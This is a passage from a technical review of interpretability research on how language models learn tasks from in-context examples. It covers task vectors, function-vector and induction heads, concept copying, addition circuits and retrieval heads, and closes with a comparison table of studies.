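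### Task vectors from the residual stream

At about the same time, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reached a similar result without identifying particular attention heads. They gave a model a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and stored its whole residual stream at the last arrow after some middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" and replaced the residual stream at the arrow with the stored vector. The later layers had access to "Corn" and the stored vector but not the examples, and the model could still answer "Yellow".

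The purpose of "Plum" was to separate the task from the query. Without it, the stored vector might already contain the answer for "Corn". The claim is that few-shot learning splits into two stages:

$$T(S, x) \approx f(x;\, \theta(S))$$

where $T(S, x)$ is the model's output for examples $S$ and query $x$. The early layers compress the examples into a task vector $\theta(S)$, and the later layers apply it to the query through the function $f$.

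Across 18 tasks and seven models, including GPT-J, LLaMA and Pythia, this procedure kept about 80–90% of normal few-shot accuracy. Without examples or a vector, the models reached only 10–20%. The procedure worked much less well than average on some tasks. GPT-J converted letters to lower case perfectly with examples, but only 46% of the time with a task vector.

These percentages do not show that task vectors work better than function vectors, because the two were tested differently. Hendel and colleagues replaced the residual stream, while Todd and colleagues added to it. Replacement removes whatever the model had computed at that position, so none of it can interfere with the new vector. Hendel and colleagues also chose the best layer for each model on separate data. These differences may explain why Todd and colleagues got only 9.5% accuracy when they added an average residual stream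 to GPT-J without examples in the prompt.

Yanaka and Yamamoto tested both methods on the same tasks in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. Both worked well for antonyms and for finding the negating word in a sentence. Task vectors still worked in later layers, but function vectors did not, as one would expect if replacement overwrites earlier results. Both methods did much worse at finding which words a negation applies to, such as "call customer service often" in "I do not call customer service often". Accuracy on this task ranged from zero to about 50%, even though the test used only sentences that the models had handled correctly with ten examples. Tasks with longer answers that depend on sentence structure may need more than one vector.

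Hendel and colleagues also tested whether a task vector can override examples that are still in the prompt. They gave a model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another:

| Examples in the prompt | Vector inserted | Accuracy on the examples' task without the vector | Accuracy on the vector's task with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the next letter | Change to upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
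| Give the last item | Give the first item | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Put the verb in the past tense | Give the "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The later layers could still attend to the examples, but the model's output mostly matched the task carried by the inserted vector. This suggests that by the middle layers, the last token already contains most of what the model uses from the examples. This test is better evidence about normal few-shot learning than a test on an empty prompt, because real examples in the prompt could also influence the output.

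Decoding gave mixed results for task vectors as well. In LLaMA 13B, the vector for translating French into English decoded to words that included "English" and "translate", which hadn't appeared in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, the vector for the same task decoded mostly to common words such as "in" and "the".

### From the examples to the vector, and from the vector to the answer

Hendel and colleagues state that they don't explain how the model forms a task vector or uses it. How models form and use function vectors is also largely unexplained. Todd and colleagues found that the FV heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, and that some of them also behave like induction heads. But an attention pattern doesn't show how a head compares "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short" and arrives at "antonym". Averaging over 100 prompts makes this harder to study because it hides what each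 example contributes. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) instead computes a separate function vector for every prompt. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still described how task vectors emerge and work as poorly understood.

Researchers know even less about how the model uses the vector to produce an answer. The vector's effect collapses when it is inserted in late layers, which shows that components after the point of insertion turn "France" and the capital-city vector into "Paris". This result doesn't show which heads or MLP layers do this, or how the same weights produce an antonym with one vector and a translation with another.

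Todd and colleagues showed that adding a function vector is often enough to start a task, but this doesn't establish how much models rely on these vectors when they learn from ordinary examples. To find out whether few-shot learning needs the FV heads, researchers have to remove those heads and measure what the model can no longer do.

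## Copying heads, function vector heads and few-shot learning

A model can't complete the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" by copying, because the answer, "small", isn't in the prompt. Yet Olsson and colleagues had proposed that induction heads, which copy earlier tokens, account for most in-context learning. FV heads, which carry function vectors, are an alternative explanation. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by ablating both kinds of head in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

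### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

They gave every head an induction score and an FV score. The induction score is much like the prefix-matching score that Olsson and colleagues measured on repeated random tokens, and the FV score is the causal effect that Todd and colleagues used to find FV heads. They classed the top 2% of a model's heads on each score as its induction heads and FV heads.

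In seven of the models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. A model with 1,024 heads has about 20 in each group, so a 15% overlap is three heads. The lack of overlap is weaker evidence in small models such as GPT-2 small, where the top 2% is only about three heads.

But the two scores are correlated. In most models, FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on FV score. Ablating the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some heads that help carry information about the task, so a drop in accuracy could come from losing either function.

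Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations with a control they call exclusion. When removing induction heads, they set aside every head in the top 2% for FV score and removed the heads with the highest induction scores among the rest. They did the reverse when removing FV heads. In each case they mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of a model's heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the FV heads, with ten examples in each prompt.

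Without exclusion, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads but less than removing FV heads. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still reduced it a lot. The two kinds of head had similar effects only in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened as models grew. The effect attributed to induction heads in earlier ablations probably came from a few heads that score highly on both measures.

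The comparison somewhat favours FV heads, though. Yin and Steinhardt selected FV heads for their causal effect on few-shot answers, but selected induction heads only for their attention pattern on random tokens, so one would expect FV heads to matter more on other few-shot tasks. Still, the result shows that a strong induction pattern is not enough to make a head important for few-shot learning.

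Redundancy could also hide some of induction heads' contribution. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that the five heads in one model that behave most clearly like induction heads account for only 60.8% of its ability to predict a repeated random string. The rest depends on heads that have almost no effect when tested one at a time. This is less of a concern in the experiments where Yin and Steinhardt removed a fifth of all heads.

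FV heads may also be of more than one kind. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examines candidate FV heads in three Pythia models and finds that some of them work against the right answer. Removing the whole group therefore measures only the net effect of the helpful and harmful heads.

### Why token-loss difference gives another ranking

Like Olsson and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt also measured the token-loss difference, using 10,000 texts. In models above about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing FV heads did, although the gap between the two effects shrank in larger models. FV heads matter more on the other measure of in-context learning, so the difference in measures explains much of the conflict with the earlier work.

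A replication on new models helps to explain why. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) compared three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design and trained on the same 100 billion tokens: an ordinary transformer, a model that started with four layers and grew by copying layers during training, and a "looped" model that ran one block of layers twice. With the same exclusion control, removing FV heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did in all three models, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more.

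Kapl and colleagues also measured how much removing heads increased the loss at each position in a text. After the early tokens, the increase stayed fairly constant for FV heads but kept growing for induction heads. This makes sense, since a longer text contains more that a head could copy.

Suppose the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. If removing FV heads adds 0.3 at both positions, the difference is still 0.4, even though the model is much worse at predicting text. If removing induction heads adds 0.1 at the 50th token and 0.3 at the 500th, the difference falls to 0.2. The subtraction cancels any damage that is the same at both positions, so the token-loss difference is a poor way to detect what FV heads do.

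How much few-shot learning depends on induction heads also varies with how a model is built. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. The grown model's induction heads seem to have multiplied through copying, since 10 of the 12 strongest came from two heads in the original four-layer network.

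Induction heads are also essential for some tasks that involve repeated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on artificial token sequences whose structure they have to learn from the prompt. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted these sequences no better than chance when all their induction heads were set to zero. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance without its induction heads but became much less accurate.

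### Copying a whole word

A head that copies one token at a time is badly suited to translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. Olsson and colleagues had found a head that matched words across languages, but did not ablate it. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified heads that copy whole words, called concept induction heads, and tested which abilities models lose without them.

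They found the heads with activation patching. For "waxwing", with the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", the test works like this:

1. Write some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again followed by "w". This is the clean prompt.
2. Replace the first half with other random tokens, so that "waxwing" no longer appears. This is the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the corrupted prompt, but give one head its output from the clean prompt at the position just before the final "w".
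4. Measure how much the probability of "ax" rises after the "w".

Averaged over a set of words $C$, the concept-copying score of head $k$ is

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big[P(c_2 \mid \tilde p_c,\; a_k := a_k^{\text{clean}}) - P(c_2 \mid \tilde p_c)\Big]$$

where $c_2$ is the second token of word $c$, $\tilde p_c$ is the corrupted prompt and $a_k$ is the head's output. The "w" is already in the corrupted prompt, so a head that carries only the next token, "w", should do little to help the model predict "ax". To find token heads, which copy one token at a time, Feucht and colleagues put more random tokens in place of the word and measured the effect on the very next token.

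The two rankings had few heads in common, and the two kinds of head attended to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". This would be expected if the model has assembled the word's meaning by its last token. Single heads had tiny effects, however. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, about ten times the effect of the next head. The score is useful for ranking heads, but ablating many heads at once gives better evidence of what they do.

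For these ablations, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list with the first nine answers filled in. The model had to supply the tenth. In Llama-2-7b, the two kinds of head had clearly different roles:

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
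| Put words in capitals | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give a synonym or antonym | Little change | Much worse |

Each ablation damages a task that the other leaves intact, so the result can't just reflect one group of heads being more important or one task being harder. The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them by token or by meaning.

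With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. For example, it turned "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" into "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a shorter, equivalent expression. This behaviour isn't reliable, however. The other models' rewritten code was wrong, and when OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b had to write out a whole list of English words, they copied none of them.

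The separation was also weaker in Pythia-6.9b, where removing token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms too. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two kinds of copying may still be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other three models were trained on at least 2 trillion. This is only a guess, since the models also differ in other ways. Even in Llama-2-7b, the separation was weaker for single-token words.

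### Meaning and language in a translation

Concept heads and FV heads are hard to tell apart by ablation, because removing either kind ruins translation. Their scores are also weakly correlated, and in each of the two Llama models, the same head ranks first on both. But translation may need the two kinds for different reasons, since translating "child" into Chinese requires both the meaning of the word and the language of the answer.

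Feucht and colleagues separated the two by patching between translation prompts. They took the outputs of Llama-2-7b's concept heads while the model translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to give the Chinese word for "child", so the patch had changed the word's meaning but not the output language. Patching about 80 heads worked best.

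Patching FV heads had the opposite effect. When their outputs from a French-to-English prompt were inserted into a German-to-Russian one, the model still translated the original German word, but into English. This is good evidence that the two kinds of head do different jobs, though the effect didn't appear for every pair of languages. Patching FV heads from the Spanish-to-Italian prompt into the Japanese-to-Chinese one failed to switch the output to Italian.

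Yin and Steinhardt's ablations showed that token-by-token copying contributes little to few-shot learning in larger models, but they did not test copying in general. Their induction score measures attention to the next token in random text, and Feucht and colleagues found that concept heads mostly score low on similar tests, so most concept heads would not have counted as induction heads.

### Whether few-shot learning needs induction first

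Induction heads could still matter during training, even if few-shot learning hardly uses them afterwards. Yin and Steinhardt looked at eight snapshots of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and FV scores began to rise at around step 16,000. Many heads that became FV heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their FV scores rose. No head that ended training as an induction head had a high FV score earlier in training.

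Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. They favour the first, that induction is a stepping stone which helps a model learn the more complex FV mechanism, which then replaces it. This fits the finding that few-shot accuracy started to improve when induction heads appeared, long before FV scores rose, but it doesn't explain why some FV heads never had a high induction score. The second conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with something else. If so, FV heads with low induction scores should matter less, but removing them still damaged few-shot accuracy.

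Feucht and colleagues saw a similar pattern in OLMo-2-7b, where some of the top concept heads had first been good at copying tokens, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia. A head's history can't show that its early role was necessary for its later one. A head that is already good at finding relevant earlier tokens may simply be easy to adapt. To test for necessity, researchers have to change what a model learns.

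Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, did this in a small network with two attention layers. Each prompt contained four items with their labels, then a fifth item to label. The labels depended on which of three tasks was in force, so the network had to infer the task. Copying a label from the examples wouldn't solve it. Accuracy rose in three steps:

- At 30–40%, the network ignored the examples and relied on labels it had memorised.
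- At about 75%, it also used the labels in the prompt, but not which item each belonged to.
- At 100%, its first layer tied each label to its item, and its second layer combined the results.

The middle step works by elimination. In a simpler version with two tasks, $K$ items and a different label for each item, the network can narrow the answer to two candidates from memory. If one of them already belongs to another item in the prompt, the other must be right. This happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and otherwise the network has to guess, so its accuracy should be

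$$\frac{4}{K-1} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{4}{K-1}\right) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

The predicted values are 79% for eight items and 56% for 32, and networks restricted to this circuit came very close to them. The same circuit could help explain why language models often do fairly well when the examples' labels are shuffled.

The final circuit shares its first step with induction, where a previous-token head also ties each token to the one before it. Minegishi and colleagues take this as a sign that learning to copy can contribute to learning tasks. But their network learned the shared step without first learning to copy, so induction isn't necessary in principle. It is less clear how well this carries over to language models. In GPT-2 XL, they found attention patterns in roughly the same order across layers, but they averaged over all the heads in each layer and didn't intervene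 on any of them.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether extra practice at copying helps a language model learn from examples, as it might if induction were a step towards few-shot learning. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on text mixed with repeated strings of 20 random tokens, which they added with decreasing frequency while keeping the amount of computation fixed. In the two smaller models, induction heads appeared in earlier layers and there were slightly more of them, but few-shot results hardly changed.

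The results at 1 billion parameters, the largest size tested, are harder to interpret. Sabry and Belz conclude that the random strings reliably increased induction activity, but at this size the model trained only on natural text had 12 heads with positive induction scores, compared with six. It also did best on simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing one from a list, so stronger induction still went together with better few-shot results. The random strings also replaced natural text in training, and all the models trained with them were worse at predicting ordinary text.

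In the models trained on natural text, removing the top induction heads in each layer reduced scores on these tasks by 15–23%, much more than removing random heads. Sabry and Belz didn't exclude FV heads from the removal. Their result resembles Yin and Steinhardt's ablations without that exclusion, in which induction heads also seemed to matter, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt's findings.

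Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a more direct experiment by discouraging induction from the start of training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on ordinary text but ignored its errors wherever an induction head could have predicted the token. For example, if "w" followed by "ax" had already appeared, and "w" then appeared again, the model learned nothing from predicting the second "ax". This rule removed 31.7% of the tokens from the training signal. The few-shot figures below are averages over 34 tasks that require the model to generate its own answer, such as naming a capital city.

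| | Ordinary training | Copying discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that ever exceeded 80% on the induction test | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Few-shot accuracy | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot accuracy when no example shares the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Ignoring the same number of tokens at random left copying almost intact, at 93.5%, so training on fewer tokens didn't cause the loss of copying. Few-shot ability emerged at about the same time in both models. FV heads and concept heads still developed, and FV heads still mattered for these tasks. This is the best evidence that few-shot learning doesn't depend on the sudden appearance of strong induction heads.

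When no example shares the right answer, every answer in the prompt is wrong for the new question, so a model that copies less has an advantage. The last row therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model with less copying was better at learning tasks. The ordinary model's drop from 20.6% to 15.1% suggests that some of its apparent few-shot ability came from copying answers.

The token-loss difference got worse over training in the model with less copying, even as that model learned to do few-shot tasks. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that a model couldn't predict by copying, the sudden early jump in the ordinary model disappeared. The jump Olsson and colleagues observed was therefore probably the onset of copying, not of in-context learning in general.

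The experiment weakened induction but did not eliminate it. At the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, so a few weak induction heads may still help FV heads to form. A stricter version of the rule, which also covered pairs of similar tokens, cut copying by 89% and lowered few-shot accuracy on the usual prompts, but it also removed more than half of the training signal. The main comparison used one training run of each kind, though two further runs and a 2.8-billion-parameter model showed similar trends.

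## How examples build a function vector, and where one vector is not enough

Knowing that FV heads matter for few-shot learning doesn't explain how a model infers a task from a few examples. This inference is easiest to study when the tasks differ only in one number. Given "5→18, 21→34, 40→", a model has to infer that the rule is to add 13, and then answer "53". In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 30 of these tasks, one for each added number $k$ from 1 to 30. They worked mainly on Llama-3-8B-instruct and gave it five examples in each prompt.

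### Three heads that carry an inferred number

Todd and colleagues chose FV heads by testing them one at a time. Hu and colleagues searched for a small set of heads whose combined output works best as a function vector. With a vector built from the 33 heads they found, the model answered correctly 85% of the time, close to the 87% it reached with examples. With a vector built from the top 33 heads in the older ranking, it reached only 31%, so a function vector that works badly may just reflect a poor choice of heads. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) pick the heads whose output differs most from what their average attention would predict. This takes much less computation, and they report results comparable to the older method's.

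Further ablations narrowed the 33 heads to three (13.6, 15.1 and 15.2) of the model's 1,024. The vector from these three heads still reached 79% accuracy. Each head's output has 128 dimensions, but six directions accounted for 97% of the variation between the 30 tasks. Restricting the three heads to those directions lowered accuracy only to 76%.

Within the six directions, Hu and colleagues found Fourier features of $k$, with periods 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The four faster waves have the same values for 3, 13 and 23, so they can encode only the last digit of $k$. The two slower waves distinguish these numbers. When they kept only the faster waves in a head's output, the model usually got the last digit of the answer right, even when the whole answer was wrong. When they removed those waves, nearly all the wrong answers came from errors in the last digit. Removing only the wave with period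 2 made little difference, perhaps because the two waves with period 10 already determine whether $k$ is even.

These periods are similar to the ones that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J, but here they describe a number that appears nowhere in the prompt. To find out where it comes from, Hu and colleagues split each head's output at the last token by source position. Position $j$ contributes

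$$A_j\, h_j W_{OV}\, \Pi$$

where $A_j$ is the attention to that position, $h_j$ is the residual stream there and $\Pi$ keeps only the head's six directions. The contributions were largest at the examples' answers. In a prompt whose examples followed different rules, each answer contributed a signal for its own example's difference, which would be 13 for "5→18" and 5 for "21→26".

The residual stream at "18" must therefore contain some information about its difference from 5 before the three heads read it. Hu and colleagues don't explain how earlier layers do this subtraction. The studies of ordinary addition in open models left a similar gap.

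Hu and colleagues also found that the signals from different examples tended to vary in opposite directions. For head 15.2, the ten pairwise correlations added up to about −1.74 on average. If five signals have equal variance, the variance of their total is proportional to $5 + 2S$, where $S$ is this sum of correlations. This gives about 1.5 here, compared with 5 for independent signals, so the total is much steadier than it would be if the signals were independent. Hu and colleagues call this self-correction and suggest that later examples correct errors from earlier ones. That is plausible, but they inferred it from correlations, which don't show that one signal responds to another.

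In two smaller Llama models, three heads in a single layer were again enough. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of those heads, with its output multiplied by five, gave the right answer 95% of the time, compared with 64% for the model with examples. In Qwen-2.5-7B, three heads reached only 29%, compared with 91% for the model with examples, and only one of the three showed clear waves. The other two heads' outputs change abruptly at each multiple of ten, which Hu and colleagues think is because Qwen splits numbers into digits.

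The heads involved also depend on the task. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies addition examples whose answers are off by one. It uses path patching to identify three "function induction" heads in layers 23 and 26 of Llama-3 8B, well after the layers that Hu and colleagues found. The model may have to compute the ordinary sum before adjusting it.

In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use simplified mathematical models of few-shot learning to predict that task information will concentrate in a few dimensions. They also say that finding those dimensions doesn't recover the full circuit.

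### Whether the examples' contributions add up

Most tasks don't have a number like $k$ to read off, but each example could still contribute its own vector. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* tests this on tasks such as naming capital cities, mainly in Gemma 2 2B:

1. Run a prompt with $n$ examples and add up the FV heads' outputs at the last token. This gives a function vector $v$ for that one prompt.
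2. Run it again for each example $i$, but let the last token attend only to that example and the new word. Call the resulting vector $v_i$.
3. Find the weights $w_i$ for which the sum below comes closest to $v$, using the same weights for a whole batch of prompts.

$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The sum closely matched the real vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Adding the sum to prompts without examples also recovered most of the real vector's effect on accuracy.

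This partly follows from how attention works, because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions. If the examples' internal vectors stayed fixed, their contributions to that head would have to add. The paper does report a statistical check that the fit isn't trivial, but it is more informative that one set of weights works for many prompts with different words.

But the examples affect one another before the FV heads add them up. If the task is to put verbs in the past tense, the example "put: put" is ambiguous because it also fits the rule "repeat the word", while "go: went" does not fit that rule. In a normal run, earlier examples can change how the model represents later ones. To measure this effect, the researchers blocked attention between examples and compared the results with normal runs.

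The researchers used prompts with ten past-tense examples, three of them unambiguous. Those three received 61% of the FV heads' attention to examples in normal runs, but only 32%, about their share of the prompt, when the examples were isolated from one another. The preference depends on the examples' keys, since it disappeared when the researchers gave the ambiguous examples keys taken from unambiguous ones. On prompts without ambiguous examples, the heads mostly favoured recent examples, and interaction between examples made the heads' attention more even.

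Interaction could improve the function vector by changing where the heads attend or by changing what they copy. To separate these, the researchers took the queries and keys from either the normal or the isolated run, and did the same for the values, which determine what a head copies. Let $F(q, v)$ be the accuracy with the resulting function vector, where $q$ is 1 if the queries and keys come from the normal run and 0 otherwise, and $v$ here is the same for the values. The contribution of attention is then

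$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

Suppose accuracy is 40% without the normal queries, keys or values, 60% with only the normal queries and keys, 45% with only the normal values, and 70% with all three. Attention then contributes 22.5 points of the 30-point gain, and the values contribute the other 7.5. In the actual experiments, attention usually contributed more and its effect was more consistently positive, while changes to the values sometimes made the vector worse.

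On most ambiguous tasks, the examples themselves determined which of them the heads preferred, while the new word mainly affected how much attention the examples received in total. Capitalisation was an exception, because the new word also helped to select the examples. FV heads seem to attend more to the examples that reveal the task, whereas theoretical models of few-shot learning often assume that a model attends to examples whose inputs resemble the new one.

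The contributions are therefore approximately additive once they reach the FV heads, but each example's weight depends on what the other examples have already made clear.

### How retrieval heads use the vector

Once the function vector is at the last token, later layers must turn it into an answer. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied this step with arbitrary words in a fixed pattern. After lines such as "dog^pen^dog" and "sun^box^sun", a model that follows the ABA rule should complete "red^cat^" with "red". Under the other rule, ABB, the answer is "cat". The words have no useful associations, so the model must use their positions in the pattern.

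Wessel started from a circuit that Yang and colleagues had described in 2025, which has three groups of heads:

- Symbolic abstraction heads act at the third word of each example and convert words into variables, such as A and B.
- Symbolic induction heads act at the last token and determine which variable should come next.
- Retrieval heads also act at the last token and fetch the word that the variable stands for.

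In Gemma 2 2B, head 14.0 is the strongest symbolic induction head and head 18.6 is the strongest retrieval head. The model's accuracy on ABA rose from 17% with one example to 99% with ten. The leading heads stayed mostly the same, while their causal effects grew by up to eight times. Wessel concludes that examples strengthen the signal in a circuit that already exists. Examples don't change a model's weights, so the heads had to exist already. It is more interesting that the model uses much the same heads with one example, when it usually fails, as with ten, when it almost always succeeds.

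Wessel tested whether those heads could work without examples by copying the outputs of seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads from ten-example prompts into a prompt containing only the two words to complete. ABA accuracy rose from 1% to 56%. Copying from ABB prompts made the model favour the second word instead. Copying only the retrieval heads' outputs gave 18% on ABA, so delivering the answer directly didn't account for most of the effect.

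Wessel then extracted a function vector for each rule, multiplied it by 25 and added it at layer 12, again without examples. The table also shows accuracy when Wessel set one group of heads to zero at the last token:

| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| FV | 86% | 88.5% |
| FV, without symbolic induction heads | 65% | 89% |
| FV, without retrieval heads | 13% | 28.5% |
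| Random vector of the same size | 0% | 0.5% |

The vector can mostly replace the symbolic induction heads, but it still needs the retrieval heads. This is consistent with the vector specifying "the first word" and the retrieval heads retrieving that word, "red". It would also explain how a vector averaged over many prompts can work on new words.

However, "red" isn't at the last token, so some head has to move it there no matter how the model represents the rule. Removing the retrieval heads shows that the model needs them to fetch the word, but not that they read the function vector directly. Path patching from the vector to those heads' queries would test that better. Still, the damage was fairly specific, since removing the seven symbolic induction heads had much less effect.

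The vector also needed a lot of amplification. ABA accuracy was 2% without amplification, 22% at five times the normal strength and 55% at ten times, but it fell back to 21.5% at 100 times. The experiment therefore shows what an amplified vector can trigger, which may differ from what the same signal does in a normal run. Wessel tested function vectors only in Gemma 2 2B, and only on patterns whose answer is already in the prompt. An antonym usually isn't in the prompt, so the model must find it in some other way.

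### Vectors that appear just before the answer

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* finds that, on most tasks, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models have a usable task representation at particular tokens rather than throughout the prompt. In the prompts it used, each question follows "Q:" and each answer follows "A:". Task vectors taken from the colon just before the answer worked well on most tasks. Vectors from the other formatting tokens, such as "Q" or the line break, had almost no effect on most tasks, even when the researchers inserted them at the matching token in the new prompt.

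Yet linear probes could identify the task almost perfectly at all of these tokens. Differences in vocabulary may have helped the probes, but accuracy was still high on nine list tasks that shared the same words. The model seems to represent the task throughout, but only converts this information into a form that can trigger the task when it is about to answer.

More examples generally produced better vectors. The exceptions in Gemma 3 were two tasks: counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. Even with 32 examples, the vectors for these tasks recovered less than half of the models' normal accuracy. The researchers suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, and that a vector at one token may not be able to restart that process.

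Answers with several parts caused similar problems. In one task, the model had to translate the first word into French and give the antonym of the second, so "liberal, continue" became "libéral, stop". On mixed tasks like this one, the vector from the colon triggered only the first part. The researchers then inserted vectors at the comma before a later part. Vectors from the colon gave less than 1% accuracy on that part in Gemma 3, while vectors from the corresponding comma gave 30–46%, depending on the model's size. The model therefore seems to form much of its representation of the second task only after finishing the first.

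Function vectors failed in Gemma 3, but task vectors worked in the same models, so the failure doesn't show that these models lack a transferable task representation. The researchers suspect that function vectors are too weak compared with Gemma 3's large residual stream. Wessel's results make this more likely, since the unscaled vector barely worked in Gemma 2 2B either. Function vectors did work in Qwen3, again mainly at the colon before the answer.

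### Mappings and prompts that need more than one vector

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* cites *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* among the papers that reveal limits of task vectors. One possible limit is easy to derive in a common simplified model of few-shot learning. With vectors as outputs, the model's answer for a new input $x$ is

$$\hat y = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

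where $(x_i, y_i)$ are the examples and $\eta$ is a constant. Suppose the task is to swap two coordinates, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and (0, 1) becomes (1, 0). With both examples and $\eta = 1$, the formula gives the right answer for every input. But if a task vector acted like a single example $(\bar x, \bar y)$, the answer would be $\eta\,\bar y\,(\bar x \cdot x)$, which is always a multiple of $\bar y$. No choice of $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ could turn (1, 0) into (0, 1) and also (0, 1) into (1, 0).

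Language models aren't this simple. Finding antonyms also requires swapping pairs of words, yet a single function vector often works for that in GPT-J. This is presumably because later layers already contain the pairs. A limit of this kind should matter more when the model has to learn the mapping from the examples than when the vector only has to select a mapping the model has already learned.

Function vectors and task vectors both did badly at finding the words a negation applies to, but the cause is less certain. Yanaka and Yamamoto found that GPT-J did poorly at this task even with ten examples, extracting the negated words correctly 56.9% of the time, while a simple baseline reached 55.7%. GPT-J may never have inferred the rule, in which case it had no representation of the rule for a vector to capture. Qwen3-4B reached 76.0%, so the vectors' failure in that model is better evidence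 of a limit on the vectors. But Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell to 32.6% when it had to give only the last negated word, and to zero when it had to label every token, so the model's own ability to do the task also depended on the format.

Instructions and examples may produce different vectors. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson and colleagues (2025) extended function vectors to instructions. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* cites their work as evidence that instructions and examples complement each other, and suggests that the FV heads could add the two signals much as they add examples. This would be consistent with the finding by Opiełka and colleagues that the same relation produces nearly perpendicular vectors in different question formats. An instruction and a set of examples could both lead to the right answer without producing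 the same vector.

The best causal evidence so far concerns the middle of the process, where FV heads weight the examples and add their contributions. The retrieval heads partly explain the next step, for one kind of pattern in one small model. Much less is known about how earlier layers work out the relation within each example, or how later layers use a vector for "add 13" or "antonym" to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt.

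## What the cases share and where they differ

The gaps in what researchers know about function vectors have parallels in the other cases.

| Behaviour | Largest model tested | Main method | How much it recovers | Replication | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying repeated text | Two layers for the weights, 13 billion parameters for attention patterns | Reading weights, ablation | About 75% of the effect of an induction head's attention, in a two-layer model | Several groups | Smaller role in few-shot learning |
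| Choosing a name | GPT-2 medium | Path patching | 87% of the logit difference, but other ablation methods give very different scores | Similar heads in GPT-2 medium, a different circuit in Pythia | The model weighs duplicated names instead of discarding them |
| Modular addition | Four layers, trained only on this task | Fourier analysis, replacing neurons with formulas | Nearly everything in a one-layer network | Many networks, several architectures | Some networks use the pizza algorithm, not the clock |
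| Addition in open models | Llama 3 and 3.1 8B | Patching, neuron ablation, fitted helix | Faithfulness of 0.97, but not the step that combines the numbers | Broad agreement on location | Heuristics and helix still compete |
| Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attribution graphs | Separate paths for rough size and last digit, with no overall score | Impossible outside Anthropic without the weights | None yet |
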